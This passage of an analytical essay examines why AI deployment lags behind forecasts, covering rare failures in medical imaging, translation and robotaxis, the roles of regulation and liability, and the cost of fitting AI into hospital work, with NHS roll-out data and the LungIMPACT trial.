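The rule of three assumes that the test cases resemble the cases in real use, which is often untrue in medical imaging. Mousa reports that an imaging model's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Hospitals use different scanners, record data differently and treat different patients, and a model may have learned details specific to one hospital. Of the 2024 models whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested at a single hospital. A larger test at the same hospital would reduce uncertainty about how the model performs there but reveal little about how it performs elsewhere.

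Developers also tend to leave hard cases out of their training collections, which usually include only scans with a clear diagnosis and exclude blurred, dark or oddly angled images. Children, women and ethnic minorities are often underrepresented. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks on the image. A person would recognise a staple at once, but the error would barely lower the model's average score if few patients in the test had staples.

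A hospital that wants to use such a tool safely has to test it again on its own scans, so the delay recurs at every site, whereas engineers can fix a software bug once for everybody.

### One wrong word

In translation, one wrong word can reverse an instruction. American doctors write "hold your blood thinner" when they want a patient to stop taking it for a while. If a program translates "hold" with a verb that means "keep", the patient will go on taking the drug, even though almost every word of the translation is correct.

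In a 2021 study by Breena Taira and colleagues, Google Translate kept the overall meaning of emergency-department instructions 94% of the time in Spanish but only 55% in Armenian. One instruction said to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, because the patient's level was too high. A Chinese translation said to stop taking soybean. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a federal judge in Kansas excluded drug evidence because a state trooper had used Google Translate to ask for permission to search a car. The Spanish came out closer to "Can I find the car?", so the driver's answer did not count as consent.

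These cases involve older systems, and current ones make fewer mistakes, but showing that harmful mistakes are rare still takes many tests. To show that fewer than one patient in 1,000 receives a harmful mistranslation, a hospital would need to check about 3,000 sets of instructions in each language and find none. Elaine Khoong's team checked 100 sets in its 2019 study.

### How developers launch anyway

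Developers usually deploy a system before it can handle every rare case. They restrict it to settings where those cases are unlikely to come up, or put a person where they are likely.

Waymo's limited service areas show how a developer can launch before its cars can handle every condition. The developer can map a few hundred square miles, exclude bad weather and fast roads, and start when the cars are good enough for the remaining conditions. Each expansion to a new city, snow or freeways then brings back some of the failures that the limits had prevented.

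Remote helpers deal with some of the remaining cases. Transport engineer Steven Shladover's Scientific American article *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype* lists their tasks, such as guiding a car around an obstacle, interpreting a police officer's gestures, or deciding when it may break a traffic rule. Waymo says remote assistance is part of why it could grow safely. But remote help works only if the car detects that something is wrong, and a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one won't request it.

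Other systems decline hard cases, as the eye-screening software IDx-DR does with poor photographs. Declining these cases can make the error rate on the rest low enough for approval, but patients whose photographs are rejected still need an eye specialist, so the clinic can't do without one.

Human review is the most common safeguard, but it catches fewer errors than it would if reviewers' mistakes were independent of the software's. If software and a radiologist each missed 5% of cancers independently, together they would miss only 0.25%. Their errors are not independent, because people tend to trust the machine. Mousa describes a 2004 experiment in which breast-screening specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group without prompts found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had missed. A 2011 review found that clinicians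 were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision when a system gave them incorrect advice. Newer software may do better, since AI support raised detection in the MASAI trial, but reviewers' errors are still not independent of the software's.

All four methods allow an earlier launch but slow wide use. On an S-curve, adoption starts earlier, but its ceiling or growth rate is lower until engineers can remove the restriction. A company may then meet its promised launch date in one suburb but miss a forecast of national use by a decade.

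### How many years?

The delay is easiest to estimate for cars. Karpathy recalls a flawless demonstration ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, in a car from the project that became Waymo. The first public driverless service opened six years later, and freeway rides began five years after that. Arizona required little of self-driving companies, and Google had plenty of money, so neither regulation nor funding explains most of the first six years. The pandemic added several months at most. Rare failures probably account for four or five of those six years, and much of the time since, though nobody has measured this directly.

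Rare failures have caused less delay in medical imaging, and their effect there is harder to isolate. Poor accuracy at new hospitals is a good reason not to let AI read scans alone, but hospitals also kept their radiologists for tasks where AI had matched them in a trial. In translation, rare failures did not delay casual use, but they have delayed unsupervised use in hospitals and courts for as long as the technology has existed. The size of the delay therefore depends on how much harm an error does and how easily the user can spot it. A forecaster can judge both before knowing anything about the model.

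### What forecasters wrote about it

The people building self-driving cars knew about rare failures. In his 2015 talk, Chris Urmson hoped that his son, who would be old enough to drive in four and a half years, would never need a licence. He also showed a Google car meeting a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck around the road, and said that his team simulated three million miles of driving a day. His team was working on the problem, but four and a half years was too little time. Karpathy also underestimated the time needed when he thought, after his Palo Alto ride, that the technology was very close.

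Forecasters outside the industry were more likely to overlook rare failures. Most participants in the Wharton tournament who doubted that Waymo would launch by mid-2018 cited legal worries and public mistrust. Hinton's argument about radiologists was about how accurately AI would read images on average.

Some sceptics recognised the problem of rare failures but overestimated its effect. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, for instance, thought ambiguous sentences ruled out human-quality machine translation. Shladover, writing shortly after the industry's 2020 deadline passed, expected automated ride-hailing to remain limited through the 2020s and thought it would take decades to approach nationwide deployment at the pace of the time. He was right that it would start in small mapped areas with remote support, but Waymo's 13 operating areas are probably more than his description implied. Anyone who treated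 the 275-million-mile figure as a condition for launch would also have been far too pessimistic, because Waymo drove nearly all of its miles after opening to the public.

The written record therefore suggests that the engineers, at least, were more likely to have underestimated the problem of rare failures than to have been unaware of it. Demonstrations make this error easy because they can't show how much more reliable a system must become. A car that fails on one ride in 100 and a car that fails on one in 10,000 will both almost always give a visitor a perfect ride. Under the 95% confidence test behind the rule of three, a single perfect ride is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

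## How much delay comes from regulation and liability?

Companies often blame regulators when their forecasts slip. In April 2019, for example, Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis within about a year, and said the need for regulatory approval would keep them from running everywhere. One way to test such claims is to ask whether any company had a working system that lacked only legal permission. If none did, the law did not cause the delay, however strict it was.

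Law can slow deployment in three ways. A permit requirement or a ban can hold back a ready product. An authority can stop a service after an accident, in which case the failure caused at least part of the delay. Liability, meaning who pays when something goes wrong, can keep a person in the job after a regulator has approved the machine.

### Driving permits

American states decide who may operate a car on their roads, and their rules for driverless cars differ widely.

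| Place | What the law required | First driverless rides for the public | Waymo open to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix area | No special permit; from 2018, a written statement to the state | October 2020 (Waymo) | October 2020 |
| Austin | No special permit until May 2026 | December 2022 (Cruise) | March 2025 |
| San Francisco | Permits from two state agencies | February 2022 (Cruise, free, at night) | June 2024 |
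| New York City | A driver with a hand on the wheel | None | None |

Waymo began running cars near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel in late 2017, and Arizona's governor welcomed the tests. The company took three more years to open the service to the public, and permit requirements did not cause that delay.

Austin is stronger evidence. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone there in a Google driverless car. Two years later Texas barred its agencies from regulating such cars. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) of a newer law shows that ban among the deleted passages. Yet Waymo opened in Austin more than nine years after Mahan's ride, and eight months after it opened to everyone in San Francisco. If permits had been the main obstacle, Waymo should have opened in Austin first.

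California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may operate without a human driver, and the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CPUC Approves Full Use of Driverless Robocabs in San Francisco*, the CPUC authorised fares in November 2020, a month after Waymo's Phoenix launch, but applicants also needed a DMV permit. Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors, applied to the DMV in the spring of 2021 and received its permit that September. It then applied to the CPUC on 5 November, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*.

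The commission approved Cruise's fares for part of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. in June 2022, after about 14 months of paperwork. But Cruise had begun offering free rides to the public only in February 2022, so it had a working public service for about four months while it waited for permission to charge.

In December 2022 Cruise and Waymo asked for permission to charge fares across the city at any hour, and the commission approved the requests by three votes to one on 10 August 2023. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) notes that both companies could already give free driverless rides at all hours, so the eight-month wait delayed revenue more than service. Waymo kept its waiting list for ten months after the vote, which suggests its own caution or its supply of cars limited it at least as much as the commission did.

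The two waits add up to about a year. This estimate comes from only a handful of cities, and companies chose San Francisco partly because their engineers lived nearby. Still, a year is a small part of the delay, since promises in this field have been five or ten years late.

### Cities where a ready service is waiting

In New York, by contrast, a service that works elsewhere is waiting for permission. In February 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow robotaxis in the state outside New York City, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026). In June, when Waymo was operating in ten other American cities, *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributed the company's exclusion from New York City to the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. Minneapolis may follow New York. *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* (Hughes, 2026) reports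 that the proposal is motivated more by protecting drivers' jobs than by safety.

A better safety record will not remove a rule whose purpose is to protect jobs, so forecasters can't use engineering progress to predict when the rule will end. For now, the New York ban has little effect on Waymo's national share. Uber and Lyft provide roughly 650,000 trips a day in the city, about 5% of the American total. At its current 125 rides per car a week, Waymo would need about 9,000 cars to carry a quarter of those trips, which is twice its whole fleet. The ban will matter more once Waymo has more cars than it needs elsewhere.

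### The Cruise suspension

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath. Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023) reports that the car dragged her 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 75 days after the commission's vote. It cited safety and Cruise's failure to disclose full details of the collision, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. The commission separately suspended Cruise's passenger service, but the company could still test cars with safety drivers (CalMatters, 2023).

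Cruise then stopped its driverless service everywhere, including in Arizona and Texas, where no authority had ordered it to. GM stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024. Regulation did not cause all of this delay, because the collision and the way Cruise reported it came first. Waymo continued under the same two agencies and opened to everyone in San Francisco eight months after Cruise stopped.

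States with light rules also react to failures. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in March 2018, eight days after one of the company's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe. California's freeway ban of November 2026 was a similar response.

### Cars without steering wheels

Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards. Many of these standards assume a human driver, for example by requiring a brake pedal. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals, so the standards did not delay the largest American robotaxi service.

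Zoox waited eleven months for permission to charge for rides on a service that was already open to the public. Its vehicle has no manual controls, but the company certified in July 2022 that the vehicle met federal safety standards, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next March, according to Korosec (2025), *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis*. In August 2025 the agency closed the case and let Zoox demonstrate its cars without charging for rides. Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas that September and applied for a commercial exemption the same month. It began charging on 10 August 2026, according to AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption*. The rules may have slowed Zoox before September 2025 as well, but it was still developing its service then, so nobody can say by how much.

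Zoox's exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. This limit does not constrain Zoox yet, since its demonstration fleet has 105 vehicles, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). But the two-year total of 5,000 is only slightly more than Waymo's present fleet, so the limit would matter for a national service.

The federal exemption process delayed Zoox's fares without checking how well its cars drive. NHTSA wrote in its Zoox decision that it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" from the driving system when deciding on an exemption. It could ask whether a car without a brake pedal stops in as short a distance as one with a pedal, but not whether the software brakes at the right moment.

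Tesla skipped the exemption process. It certified its two-seat Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel or pedals, and put a small number into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit of the certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Musk had promised such a car for about 2021, so he was about five years late. Waiting for federal approval can't explain the delay, because Tesla never asked for it.

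### Federal law in late 2026

The United States still has no general federal law on self-driving cars. The House passed one in 2017, but the Senate did not. Its successor, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would override state laws and allow cars without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 in February despite opposition from unions.

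Self-driving trucks have wider support. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that a House committee voted 62 to 2 in May for a $580 billion transport bill that would create the first federal framework for self-driving commercial vehicles. The bill was still not law after the November elections. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee next year, does not intend to start over, although safety advocates say the bill clears the way for untested vehicles.

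NHTSA has moved faster than Congress. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) lists four proposals since January to drop requirements that make no sense without a driver, such as a visible gear display. Once the agency finishes these and several related changes, manufacturers may no longer need exemptions. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes a three-year project the agency has started to develop the first standards for how well an automated car must drive. Unless that work finishes early, a national driving standard is unlikely before 2029, and until then such standards will be left to the states.

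Texas has tightened its rules by requiring companies to get state authorisation to operate automated vehicles commercially since 28 May 2026, according to the Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). Applicants certify their own vehicles, and the department must approve any application that meets the formal requirements. It can later suspend a company whose vehicles endanger the public.

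### Permission to read a scan

Medical software needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. Mousa describes two routes. If a doctor still reads the scan and signs the report, the developer only has to show that the tool performs as well as one already on the market. If no doctor reads it, the developer must also prove that the software will reject blurred scans, scans from unusual scanners and anything else it can't handle reliably. The FDA is stricter here because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

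Hundreds of assistive tools have reached the market by the easier regulatory route, yet about half of American radiologists use none, so something other than clearance limits the use of these tools.

Mammography was the only area of radiology with something close to a ready AI product for reading scans without a radiologist. The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD found in 2023 that AI alone did about as well as two radiologists. American hospitals can't act on that result because federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. Regulation may have delayed this one use by up to three years, although a hospital would reasonably want evidence from American patients first. In the rest of radiology, regulation delayed almost nothing, because hardly any system was good enough to replace the radiologist.

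In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays without a radiologist when it rates them as normal with high confidence and sends the rest to a doctor. In a 2023 study, Louis Plesner and colleagues tested it on the X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the hospitals' own reports had identified 72%. At that sensitivity it could clear only 28% of the normal X-rays, or 8% of the total, so even with regulatory approval it could replace only a small part of the radiologists' reading. The share would be larger in a clinic with healthier patients.

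### Who pays for a missed diagnosis

Regulatory approval of diagnostic software does not settle who is responsible for its mistakes. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, according to Mousa, and insurers fear that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Many policies now cover only readings "reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician," and the insurer Berkley has an "Absolute AI Exclusion" clause. Seth adds that vendors disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. A hospital that let software sign its reports would therefore carry the risk itself.

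Removing the legal obstacles to AI eye screening was not enough to produce wide use. The developer of the screening software IDx-DR promised to reimburse clinics for damages from the software's errors if they follow the approved instructions. The product has had FDA authorisation since 2018 and its own Medicare billing code since 2021. But Kevin Wu and colleagues counted only about 15,000 insurance claims for AI eye screening between 2018 and mid-2023, in a country where more than 30 million people have diabetes.

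Payment rules have also sped up deployment. Medicare paid an extra $7 for each screening mammogram that used the computer aids of the 2000s, which helped the aids spread.

Liability has not kept human drivers in robotaxis, probably because responsibility is clearer there. Waymo runs its own fleet, so an injured person knows whom to sue, and under Texas law any traffic ticket goes to the car's owner or the authorised company. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls the injury-lawsuit industry the biggest obstacle to wide adoption of safer cars. Lawyers may well influence bills in Congress, but none of the launch dates above depended on a lawsuit.

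### A translator's signature

Free translation services needed no permission, so no rule delayed their mass use. The law matters only for particular documents, and it usually requires a person to take responsibility for the translation but does not ban the use of machines. American immigration authorities, for instance, require an English translation of every foreign-language document. The translator must certify that the translation is complete and accurate and that they are competent to translate, but needs no licence and may start from a machine translation. Germany and Spain are stricter and often require a sworn translator for official papers.

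In health care, a 2024 regulation implementing Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions easily meet these conditions.

This rule came after researchers had found dangerous mistranslations in emergency departments. It treats all languages alike, but whether it now also delays a product that is ready for use depends on the language. Reviewed translations are safer than unreviewed ones, but when no translator is available at night, a patient may go home with instructions in English, which may be less safe than an unreviewed translation.

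### The case for strict rules and the case against

The Cruise case is the best argument for requiring permits. Cruise did not tell the DMV everything about the collision, and the department could stop it within weeks because Cruise needed a permit to operate. The mammography aids also support strict approval, because they spread through easy approval and extra payments even though they did not help radiologists find more cancer.

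The main argument against strict rules is that they can demand evidence only deployment can supply. A regulator who insisted on the mileage Kalra and Paddock calculated would have kept Waymo off the road and prevented it from collecting the safety data it now has.

Delay can also lead to deaths and serious injuries. By Waymo's figures, its cars had about 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. The fleet now drives about 200 million miles a year, so halting it for a year would mean roughly 40 more such crashes if people drove the same miles instead. But Waymo had driven only about a million miles without a human driver by January 2023, so a year's delay at that time would have meant less than one extra crash of this kind. Delay from strict rules therefore does more harm as fleets grow, which favours permits that expand as evidence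 of safety accumulates.

This calculation applies only to Waymo. Cathy Chase, who leads Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that there is no evidence yet that autonomous vehicles are safe. Waymo's injury record is some evidence of safety, but her statement is fair for Zoox and the Cybercab, which have driven far less.

### What forecasters expected of the law

Musk overrated regulation as a cause of delay. Texas required no permit for most of the period in which he was promising driverless Teslas, yet Tesla still launched there in 2025 with an employee in every car. Participants in the Wharton tournament who cited legal worries about Waymo's launch also overrated regulation, since Arizona was willing to allow it. Litman expects years of "testing and regulatory approval" before self-driving cars are on sale in most places. Testing has taken years, but approval has usually taken months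 where officials were willing to give it.

The hospital executive Mitchell Katz blamed regulation for keeping radiologists in their jobs. That is plausible for mammograms, but for most other scans the software isn't good enough yet.

Other forecasts gave too little weight to the law. GM promised cars without steering wheels for 2019 and asked NHTSA for an exemption in January 2018, but the agency never granted it. GM would probably have missed its date even with approval, since its Cruise unit did not carry the public in driverless cars of any design until 2022. The LEAP experts may also have overlooked legal barriers in places like New York in their robotaxi forecast for 2027.

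Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists did not address who would be liable for a missed tumour. Liability may remain an obstacle in radiology after regulatory limits are lifted, because insurers can refuse to cover a reading that the FDA allows. It could also speed adoption. If John Halamka of the Mayo Clinic is right that not using AI will soon count as malpractice, the fear of lawsuits that now keeps radiologists reading scans will also oblige them to use the software.

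## How much delay comes from the cost of fitting AI into existing work?

A hospital can buy an AI tool that works, has regulatory clearance and leaves every decision to a doctor, and still need more than a year to start using it. Fitting the tool into existing work causes this delay. Evidence from England's National Health Service (NHS) shows the delay unusually clearly, because officials set dates in advance and independent researchers recorded what followed.

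### An NHS deadline

In June 2023 the UK government promised, in *£21 million to roll out artificial intelligence across the NHS*, tools that would help hospitals treat people more quickly "this winter". The fund paid for software that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays and CT scans, mainly to find lung cancer sooner. The money went to 66 of England's 124 acute trusts (the public bodies that run general hospitals), which bought the software through 12 regional imaging networks. NHS England, the agency in charge, expected the networks to sign contracts in November 2023 and the hospitals to start using the tools in December.

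Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, studied ten of the networks and followed three closely.

| Network | Contract signed (plan: November 2023) | Tools go into use (plan: December 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| A | March 2024, 4 months late | September to December 2024, 9 to 12 months late |
| B | May 2024, 6 months late | July to December 2024, 7 to 12 months late |
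| C | September 2024, 10 months late | January 2025, 13 months late |

Across the whole programme, the first hospitals started using the tools in spring 2024. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using them, and by June 2025, 43 were. Digital Health's *It’s harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* (2025) notes that 23 trusts still did not have them 18 months after contracting was due to finish. If trusts joined at a steady rate between November and June, the 33rd started in about February 2025. The first launch was four or five months late, the halfway point about 14 months late, and the full roll-out at least 18 months late. As with robotaxis, the forecast was further off for wide use than for the first launch.

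Neither capability nor national regulation explains this delay. Suppliers had to show they complied with medical-device rules before bidding, and staff had to finish their own reading of an image before looking at the AI's. The government also provided the money, about £320,000 per trust on average.

### Where the months went

Each network received between four and nine bids and needed a panel of radiologists, radiographers and IT specialists to score them. Panel members did this on top of their clinical work, during the busy winter months, and some told the researchers that they did not know enough about AI to tell the bids apart. In total, ten panels read about 66 bids from sixteen suppliers, and the networks chose only two of those suppliers. Losing suppliers then queried the results in every network, and some brought legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign on behalf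 of their trusts, which added several weeks.

After signing, each trust had to connect the software to its own radiology systems, which store images and manage reports. Trusts had bought these systems from different companies, so engineers often repeated the work at every trust. One network had already standardised its systems, so it did this work only once. Another chose to standardise during the programme, which delayed the AI but should make the next tool easier to install.

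Every trust also had its own forms for patient safety and data protection, and many refused to accept another trust's paperwork. Some approval committees met rarely. Approval came faster at one trust because its safety officer joined a project meeting and went through the documents there. Trusts with a dedicated project manager could arrange such meetings, while elsewhere doctors and radiographers arranged them between patients.

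*Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), the final report on this phase, recommends allowing more time or paying for enough staff to go faster. It also suggests that national purchasing might free the networks to help with installation. The roll-out was so late that the researchers couldn't carry out their planned study of the tools in daily use.

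*Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* (Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2025) covers, in its second phase, only trusts that already had the AI running, so its results leave out the trusts that struggled most. In the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), three of the researchers say that the AI lowered overall costs but improved patients' health by a negligible amount. Set-up costs were modest for a radiology department, but staff time was scarce. Trusts moved clinicians and IT specialists into project management, where their inexperience sometimes delayed the start. One trust had to stop using its tool after the supplier went bankrupt.

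The researchers also warn that trusts had kept incomplete records of their set-up costs. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point*, fewer than half of 31 studies of radiology AI had counted the cost of adoption, yet nearly all judged the tools cost-effective.

In June 2026 the UK government set a new target in *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, promising £20 million to bring the tools to every trust in England by 2029. It said half of trusts already had them. In the two years after the first announcement, 43 trusts started using the tools. At that pace, the 58 acute trusts outside the original programme would need about 2.7 years, until early 2029. The target is reasonable if it means the end of 2029, although the remaining trusts may be less prepared than those that joined first.

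### Faster reports without faster diagnoses

Ministers also said the tools had given more than four million patients a faster diagnosis or all-clear for lung cancer. The best evidence on speed is less encouraging. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of 93,326 chest X-rays at five English trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. A commercial AI system analysed every X-ray, and the person writing the report could see its marks. On randomly chosen days, the system also alerted staff to X-rays it rated abnormal so they could report those first.

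| Median time from X-ray to | Days without priority alerts | Days with priority alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Written report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT scan, if within two weeks | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. If patients had kept the whole 13-hour gain, they would have received a diagnosis about half a day sooner, which is roughly 1% of 46 days. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of ten days, so it can't rule out a benefit that small. The reason for trying the alerts was that faster reports might save much more time later on, and the trial does show that they did not.

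Even a gain of half a day at one step may not shorten the total time if the next step is a bottleneck. Suppose a hospital has ten urgent CT slots a day, ten new requests a day and 80 patients waiting, so each patient waits eight days. If every report arrives half a day sooner, five more requests join the queue early, the wait grows to eight and a half days, and each patient is scanned on the same date as before. To shorten the total time, the hospital would need to add slots or use its existing ones differently.

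NHS guidance says patients should have a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and preferably on the same day. During the trial of AI to prioritise abnormal chest X-rays, staff completed 477 scans within 72 hours and 172 on the same day, although 558 patients had lung cancer. In UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*, Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, says that after the X-ray report, staff have to tell the patient, book the scan, find a clinic slot and hold a meeting of specialists.

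An earlier trial without AI changed those steps. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones straight to a CT scan. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the true effect is uncertain, but reorganising the work appears to have helped far more than reordering the queue.

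LungIMPACT measured only the value of priority alerts, because staff in both groups could see the AI's findings. It did not measure the value of having AI at all, which might come from catching cancers that people miss. In 53 cases, the AI marked an X-ray as abnormal, the human report called it normal, and the patient later received a lung cancer diagnosis, after a median of 106 days. The median was 38 days when the AI and the human report both marked the X-ray as abnormal. Acting on every mark that the human report contradicts would take a lot of work, however. The AI and the human report disagreed on 30% of X-rays, and experts who reviewed 26,505 of those cases found something to act on in about 19%.

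### A third of a radiologist's day

The same arithmetic applies to a single job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest went on supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and patients, teaching, and checking whether a requested scan was the right one. If AI speeds up a share p of a job by a factor of s, total output per person rises by a factor of:

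1 / (1 − p + p/s)

In the MASAI trial, AI support cut the number of mammogram readings by 44%. If AI cut reading time by the same share on every kind of scan, a radiologist would free up about 16% of the working day and could do 19% more work. If interpretation took no time, the increase would be 56%. A forecaster who treats reading scans as the whole job would expect a far larger effect on employment.

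Cheaper output can also raise demand, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Mousa reports that when one Vancouver hospital replaced film with digital images, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans. Yet between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%, partly because the scanners had become faster too. If AI cuts the reading time per scan by a fifth, a 25% increase in scans is enough to restore the original workload. The American caseload grew by that much between 2018 and early 2025, while the number of radiologists kept rising.

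Extra demand protects jobs only if each additional unit still needs a person's work. Free translation software enormously increased the amount of translated text, but human translators worked on almost none of the additional text. Radiologists have benefited from cheaper imaging because the law, insurers or hospital policy still require a doctor to read most scans.

### Cars, depots and empty miles

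Uber and Lyft drivers bring their own cars, clean them and keep them charged or fuelled. A robotaxi company saves the driver's pay but takes on these costs. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2021 that one of its cars with all its equipment cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which implies a price above $100,000. If a car costs $150,000, lasts five years and gives 18 rides a day, Waymo's current average, the vehicle alone costs about $4.60 per ride, or twice that at nine rides a day.

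Waymo also needs depots in every city, with land, a large electricity supply, and staff to clean the cars and check their sensors. In some cities it leaves much of this work to partners, such as Uber in Austin and Atlanta. Opening in a new city therefore involves contracts, construction and hiring, which take time even when the software is ready.

Cars also have to drive without passengers to reach the next customer or return to the depot. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Total miles rose 18% while rides fell 3%, so each ride took about 8.2 miles of driving, up from 6.7. Possible reasons include a fleet that grew faster than demand, cars preparing for new areas, and the gradual return to freeways after the summer pause. California's air regulator estimated that ride-hailing cars with human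 drivers drove a smaller share of their miles empty, 38.5%, in 2018.

Empty driving also uses staff time. Waymo's cars needed remote help at the same rate per mile in both quarters, but stops per 100 rides rose from about 3.3 to 4 because each ride involved more driving.

These costs helped to end General Motors' robotaxi business. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers for each car and that remote staff assisted a car every 2.5 to 5 miles. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the service. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and its chief executive, Mary Barra, said that running a robotaxi fleet was expensive and outside its core business. GM moved Cruise's engineers to work on driver assistance for cars it could sell.

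Cost was not the only reason. Cruise had lost its California permits and its revenue after the 2023 collision, so GM was deciding whether to pay for a restart. But Waymo was expanding under the same state rules, with a parent company willing to fund years of losses. Forecasts of deployment therefore depend on how long an investor will accept losses, which rarely matters for forecasts of benchmark scores.

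Fleet size also limits how fast robotaxis can spread. At 18 rides per car per day, companies would need about 380,000 cars to carry half of American ride-hailing trips. At $150,000 each, those cars would cost $57 billion. Better driving software could reduce the number of cars needed by keeping each one busier, but someone would still have to build and pay for them.

### The factory and the dynamo

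Economists have long compared computers, and now AI, with electric power. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why factories took so long to benefit from electricity. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. It took about two more decades for that share to reach half.

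A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Engineers placed machines close to the shafts, often in buildings of several storeys. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one electric motor and left everything else alone, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. Owners were reluctant to abandon usable buildings, so they often waited to make this change until they needed a new plant. Manufacturing productivity growth accelerated sharply in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

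The hospitals in LungIMPACT put a faster step into an unchanged process, much as owners early in this history replaced the engine and kept the shafts. The 2022 trial, by contrast, changed the order of the work.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson gave the delay a formal explanation in "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021). To use a new technology well, firms have to redesign processes, train staff and collect data. Accountants record the wages of the people doing this as a cost, but official statistics mostly don't count the improved organisation as something the firm has produced. Measured productivity therefore looks too low while firms are investing, and too high later, when they benefit from an asset that nobody counted. Drawn over time, this error looks like the letter J. Roughly:

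E = c × k − i × v

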